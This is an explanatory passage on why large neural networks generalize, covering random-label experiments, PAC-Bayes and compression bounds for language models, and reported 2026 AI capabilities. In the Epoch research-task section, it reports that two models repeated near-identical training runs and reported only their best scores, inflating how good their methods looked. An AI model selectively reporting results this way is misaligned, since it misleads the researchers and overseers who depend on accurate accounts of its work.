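With 10,000 weights, 100 units and ε = 0.1, this comes to 33 million examples. Baum and Haussler considered the constant 32 an overestimate and suspected that the logarithm might be unnecessary too. Without the constant and the logarithm, the formula becomes W/ε, or ten examples per weight for 90 percent accuracy. The engineer Bernard Widrow had already suggested this rule of thumb, and it seemed to work fairly well in practice. Baum and Haussler also proved that, on some distributions, the number of examples needed by a network with a single layer of units between input and output is roughly proportional to W/ε, whatever the learning method.

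Image-recognition networks need far fewer examples than the rule requires. Inception V3, which Google researchers published in 2015, has about 25 million weights, so at ε = 0.1 the rule requires about 250 million labelled photographs. ImageNet's training set has 1,281,167. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports that a network of this design trained on ImageNet chose the right label out of 1,000 for 78 percent of new photographs. Even for this network's error rate of 22 percent, the rule requires nearly 90 times as many photographs as it had.

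### Networks that fit random labels

One possible explanation is that training can reach only a small set of simple rules, so the network's real hypothesis class is much smaller than its number of weights suggests. Zhang and colleagues tested this by replacing every training label with a random one and training the same networks in the same way. They also used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten categories, and a network with 1.65 million weights. The table gives results for networks trained without the usual measures against overfitting.

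| Training data | Correct on training images | Correct on new images |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, true labels | 100% | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, random labels | 100% | 10% |
| ImageNet, true labels | 99.5% | 60% |
| ImageNet, random labels | 95% | 0.1% |

The networks trained on random labels could do no better than guessing on new images. Surprisingly, they could still fit the training labels, and this took only a few times longer than fitting the true ones. They could even fit images made of random pixels. When only some of the labels were random, the CIFAR-10 network memorised the wrong labels and still learned much of the real pattern.

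A bound on the gap between training error and true error is uninformative if it depends only on the network's design, the training method and the number of examples. Both CIFAR-10 runs shared all three, so such a bound has the same value for both. The gap with random labels was 90 percentage points, so a valid bound must also allow a gap of about 90 points for the true labels, where the actual gap was 14.

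Rademacher complexity gives the same result. A learner that can fit every random labelling has the highest possible Rademacher complexity, and the upper bound on its true error is then at least 100 percent. By this measure, a standard image network is far more flexible than the students who tried to learn random labels, yet it generalises well from real photographs.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n examples of d numbers each. Their construction reduces each example to a single number, sorts the examples by that number, and gives each one a unit that is active only for that example and later ones. The units' weights can then be set in order, so that each example gets the right label without changing the network's output for earlier examples. For CIFAR-10, with images cropped to 2,352 numbers, about 102,000 weights are enough,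 and the network in the experiment had 16 times as many.

Regularisation, which includes methods such as penalising large weights, does not resolve the puzzle either. On ImageNet it raised accuracy on new photographs from 60 to 78 percent, but even without it the network was 600 times as accurate as guessing. The network still fitted 91 percent of the random labels when trained with two of these methods. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle as an algorithm that generalises well without a simple class of models.

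These experiments are a counterexample to the first premise of the argument from too much data, that a learner's rule can be trusted only if the sample was large enough for the learner's hypothesis class. They do not contradict the worst-case theorems. The networks failed completely to generalize when trained on random labels, which resemble the hard cases in the no-free-lunch proof.

### The limits of uniform convergence

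Older bounds rely on uniform convergence: for nearly every sample, training error and true error are close for all the rules in a set at once. A theorist can try to tighten such a bound by considering only the rules that training produces, but Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) showed in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that even this can fail. In their examples, gradient descent finds only rules whose true error is below some small ε, but uniform convergence over just these rules gives a bound above 1 − ε.

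In one such problem, each case consists of a short part, which determines the label, and a long string of random numbers. The trained classifier uses the short part, but its weights also retain traces of the random numbers in its training examples. These traces hardly matter on a new case, because its random numbers are unrelated to the old ones. But if we reverse the sign of every random number in the training sample, we get a sample that was just as likely to come up, and on it the traces make the classifier get every case wrong. Uniform convergence has to cover such combinations of classifier and sample, although a learner would practically never be tested on a sign-reversed copy of its own training data.

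Nagarajan's thesis, *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021), adds that uniform convergence may still work for networks trained with an explicit penalty on large weights. The result is also compatible with the theorem that a class is PAC-learnable only if its VC dimension is finite. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) points out that uniform convergence can be necessary for learning a class in general and still fail to explain why one algorithm does well on one distribution.

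### Bounds that depend on the rule found

A newer type of bound depends on the rule that the learner found, not on all the rules it could have found. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, start from the following one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every rule h satisfies

R(h) ≤ R̂(h) + Δ · √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

- R(h) is the rule's average loss on new cases, and R̂(h) is its average loss on the m training examples. If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, these are error rates.
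- Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest possible loss on one example, which is 1 for error rates.
- P(h) is a weight that the theorist gives to the rule before seeing the data. The weights of all the rules add up to at most 1.

The proof resembles the one for finite classes, which in effect divides the permitted chance of failure, δ, equally among the rules. Here the share for rule h is P(h) · δ, so the bound is tighter for rules that had a high weight from the start. If all the weights are equal, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H|.

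The weight P(h) given to each rule h can be larger for rules with shorter descriptions, as in Solomonoff's method. If a file of C bits is enough to reproduce the trained network, ln(1/P(h)) is at most about C · ln 2 + 2 ln C. The number of parameters in the network then affects the bound only by changing the size of the compressed file.

For the CIFAR-10 network, the limit depends heavily on compression. At 32 bits per weight, the network's file has 53 million bits, which makes the square root in the formula about 19. Any value above 1 is useless. If the network could be compressed to 5,000 bits, the square root would be 0.19, and the true error could exceed the training error by at most 19 percentage points. A network that has memorised random labels cannot be compressed nearly as far, because recording 50,000 random choices among ten categories takes about 166,000 bits, which makes the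 square root greater than 1. The formula can therefore give a useful limit for a network trained on true labels but can never give one for a network that has memorised random labels. The older bounds could not be used to tell these two cases apart.

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, extend this idea to a learner that outputs a probability distribution Q over rules. They replace ln(1/P(h)) with the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over rules h drawn from Q. This divergence is small when Q is close to P, and equals ln(1/P(h)) when Q puts all its probability on one rule h. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies PAC-Bayes bounds to language models that act as judges.

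In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to obtain a meaningful error bound for a network with several hundred thousand weights that sorted handwritten digits into two groups. The bound was about 16 percent, while the measured error was about 3 percent. According to *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026), the best bounds for neural networks are still much weaker than estimates from ordinary tests on held-out data.

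### Guarantees for language models

Lotfi and Finzi's team obtained the first such bounds for the pretraining of large language models. They trained GPT-2-type models on about 8 million web pages and counted each page as one example, because the tokens within a page are not independent. A language model's usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. This loss has no upper limit, so the team mixed a little random guessing into the model's predictions to create one.

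The researchers made the file small enough by starting from random weights that a short program can reproduce and training only a small set of numbers that determine how the weights change. The table compares one such compressed model with an ordinary 124-million-weight model of the same design.

| Quantity | Compressed model | Ordinary model | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on next-token error | 96.4% | 100% | 99.99% |
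| Upper limit on how often the right token is not in the top 100 | 58.3% | 100% | 99.8% |
| Upper limit on loss, in bits per token | 12.1 | 70.8 | 15.6 |
| Measured loss on new text, in bits per token | 10.5 | 4.4 | |

The compressed model is guaranteed to predict at least 3.6 percent of tokens correctly, about 1,800 times the rate for random guessing, so it must have learned something beyond its training pages. But it often writes ungrammatical text. The ordinary model predicts far better but has no useful guarantee. The limits on error were roughly the same for models with up to 849 million weights, so a larger network did not need more data for an equally good guarantee. When the researchers shuffled the tokens in the training text, the limit on next-token error became useless.

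In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues instead counted each token as an example. They could do this because the theorem they used compares each token's loss with the loss expected from the text before it, so the tokens need not be independent. With so many more examples, they could compress the models much less. They obtained meaningful bounds for LLaMA2-70B, a model in practical use, just by storing its 70 billion weights less precisely. At two bits per weight, the file has 140 billion bits, but the dataset has 1.2 trillion tokens, so the square root in the formula is only about 0.2.

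The trade-off is a narrower guarantee, which covers different continuations of the passages in the training text but not passages with new beginnings. Lotfi and Kuang's team argue that this still requires generalisation, because most beginnings have many plausible continuations. They also found that as they compressed models further, the models lost memorised facts sooner than the ability to recognise patterns.

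Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, improved the token-level bound by accounting for how much the loss varies from token to token. In a typical case, a model trains on 20 tokens per weight, stores each weight in three bits, and has a training loss of about 2 nats per token (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The bound implies that its expected loss is at most about 3.8 nats per token. A loss of 2 nats is equivalent to choosing among about 7 equally likely tokens, and a loss of 3.8 nats to choosing among about 45, while random guessing means choosing among all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

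For the Pythia models, whose training data is public, this bound became tighter as the models grew. Finzi and colleagues also used the fall in loss during training to estimate how much information the models had absorbed. That information grew roughly with the square root of the number of weights, so larger models contained less information per weight. If this trend continues, the largest part of the bound will eventually shrink too.

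The tightest results are for further training of an existing model. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) covers training in which a model attempts problems and a program checks the answers. Only the change to the model has to be compressed, because the original model is fixed in advance. With 456,000 mathematics problems, a change that takes 5,000 bits to record would loosen the paper's bound by about 7 percentage points.

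The bound does not depend on how the learner found its rule, so Zhu, Alur and Kang could first train a teacher model without tight restrictions and then train a highly compressible student to imitate it. They did this for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, starting from a model with 4 billion weights. The student's guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the original model's accuracy and only 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy.

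These guarantees require that the original model did not depend on the training problems. That is hard to establish when the problems come from public collections, which may have been in its pretraining text. The guarantees also don't count the pretraining data. They concern how much a model can reliably learn from a new set of problems, given what it learned in pretraining.

### What the guarantees leave out

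None of these bounds covers distribution shift, and most concern the prediction of one token at a time. A bound on the loss per token does not determine whether a model can finish a long proof, where one wrong step may spoil the result. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee about the quality of generated text might be more relevant.

An ordinary test is usually a better way to judge a finished model than any of these bounds. If the test uses 10,000 fresh random cases, the true error is at most 1.2 percentage points above the measured error, with 95 percent confidence. This guarantee relies on the same kind of mathematics as the bounds, and it holds for a network of any size because nobody used the test cases to choose the network. Compression bounds are more useful for explaining why a large network can generalise. They show that a network must generalise if it fits enough data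 and can be compressed far enough, but they do not explain why training on real data produces such networks. They also apply only after training, so researchers cannot use them to predict which abilities a larger model will acquire.

### What trained systems can do

Evidence about those abilities has to come from the systems themselves, and by the end of 2026 they could do a great deal of advanced mathematics. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult problems whose answers a program can check. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 solved 88 percent of the hardest group, while an earlier model from the same company had scored below 10 percent in early 2026. AI systems have also proved new results, including the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October. They could not have memorised these proofs,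 because the proofs did not exist when the systems were trained.

Progress on long software tasks has been similarly fast. The research organisation METR rates tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model succeeds half of the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives METR's figures as about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022, 4 minutes in 2023, 40 minutes in 2024, 6 hours in 2025 and 12 hours by the spring of 2026. That is a more than thousandfold increase in about four years, and stronger models have come out since. However, most employers would expect a person to succeed far more than half of the time.

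In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had a system that could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher several days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's own data, the company's researchers increasingly used such agents to write code and run experiments, but rarely for high-level planning.

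Models do less well on a broader range of office work. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave models tasks its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards it applies to people. The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 percent on average. In a smaller test in February, models had failed every task.

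### A research task that models failed

Epoch AI also tested whether models can invent something new in machine learning. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment based on a recent method for training language models, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the paper that introduced the method. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access, and was asked to develop a new training method that would beat a strong existing one.

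GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, or 15 percent after accounting for its slower training. Even this improvement seems to have come from existing methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and reported the best results, which made their methods look better than they were. The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, for the same reason that a rule picked from a large class may fit its sample by luck.

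Two newer models had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra did better by partly reconstructing the published method but still did not match the original result, so carrying out a known idea was also difficult. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a separate test in which agents worked on two open-ended research questions. The researchers who had originally studied those questions rejected both of the resulting papers.

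Differences in feedback may explain part of the contrast with mathematics. A program can check a proof or run software within seconds, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems and detect its mistakes early. Judging whether a research question is worth asking takes experts and time. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because Epoch's task also had a measurable score. In that task, each attempt used some of the limited computing time, and random variation made small improvements hard to recognise.

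### What successes and failures can establish

A single success refutes the claim that no machine can learn a given ability, as GPT-3's simple sums and Guerzhoy's ImageNet example showed. But the success has to come from the ability itself and not from stored answers, so GPT-6 Astra's score on Epoch's task is poor evidence that it can invent training methods. New proofs are less open to this objection.

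The 2024 theorem concerns how fast a task's difficulty grows with its size, so successes on small cases cannot refute it. But people can only handle tasks up to a certain size. If machines learn the tasks people can do, at the sizes people can manage, they have general intelligence, even if larger versions are impossible for people and machines alike.

A model's failure at a task is weak evidence that the ability is unlearnable. Epoch's experiment tested a few models, with a fixed amount of computing, on one research problem. Owen and Bye note that recent models do far better than those of a year earlier. On FrontierMath, models scored below 10 percent at first but passed that level within months.

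Successes cannot prove that machines will learn every human ability. If a model passed 500 tasks chosen at random from everything people do, we could be more than 99 percent confident that it would pass at least 99 percent of such tasks, by the same calculation as for the black ravens. But existing tests are not a random sample, because researchers mostly choose tasks that they can describe in writing and score easily, which leaves out much physical work and projects that take months or years. Even with a random sample, the remaining 1 percent could include an ability that no machine will ever learn.
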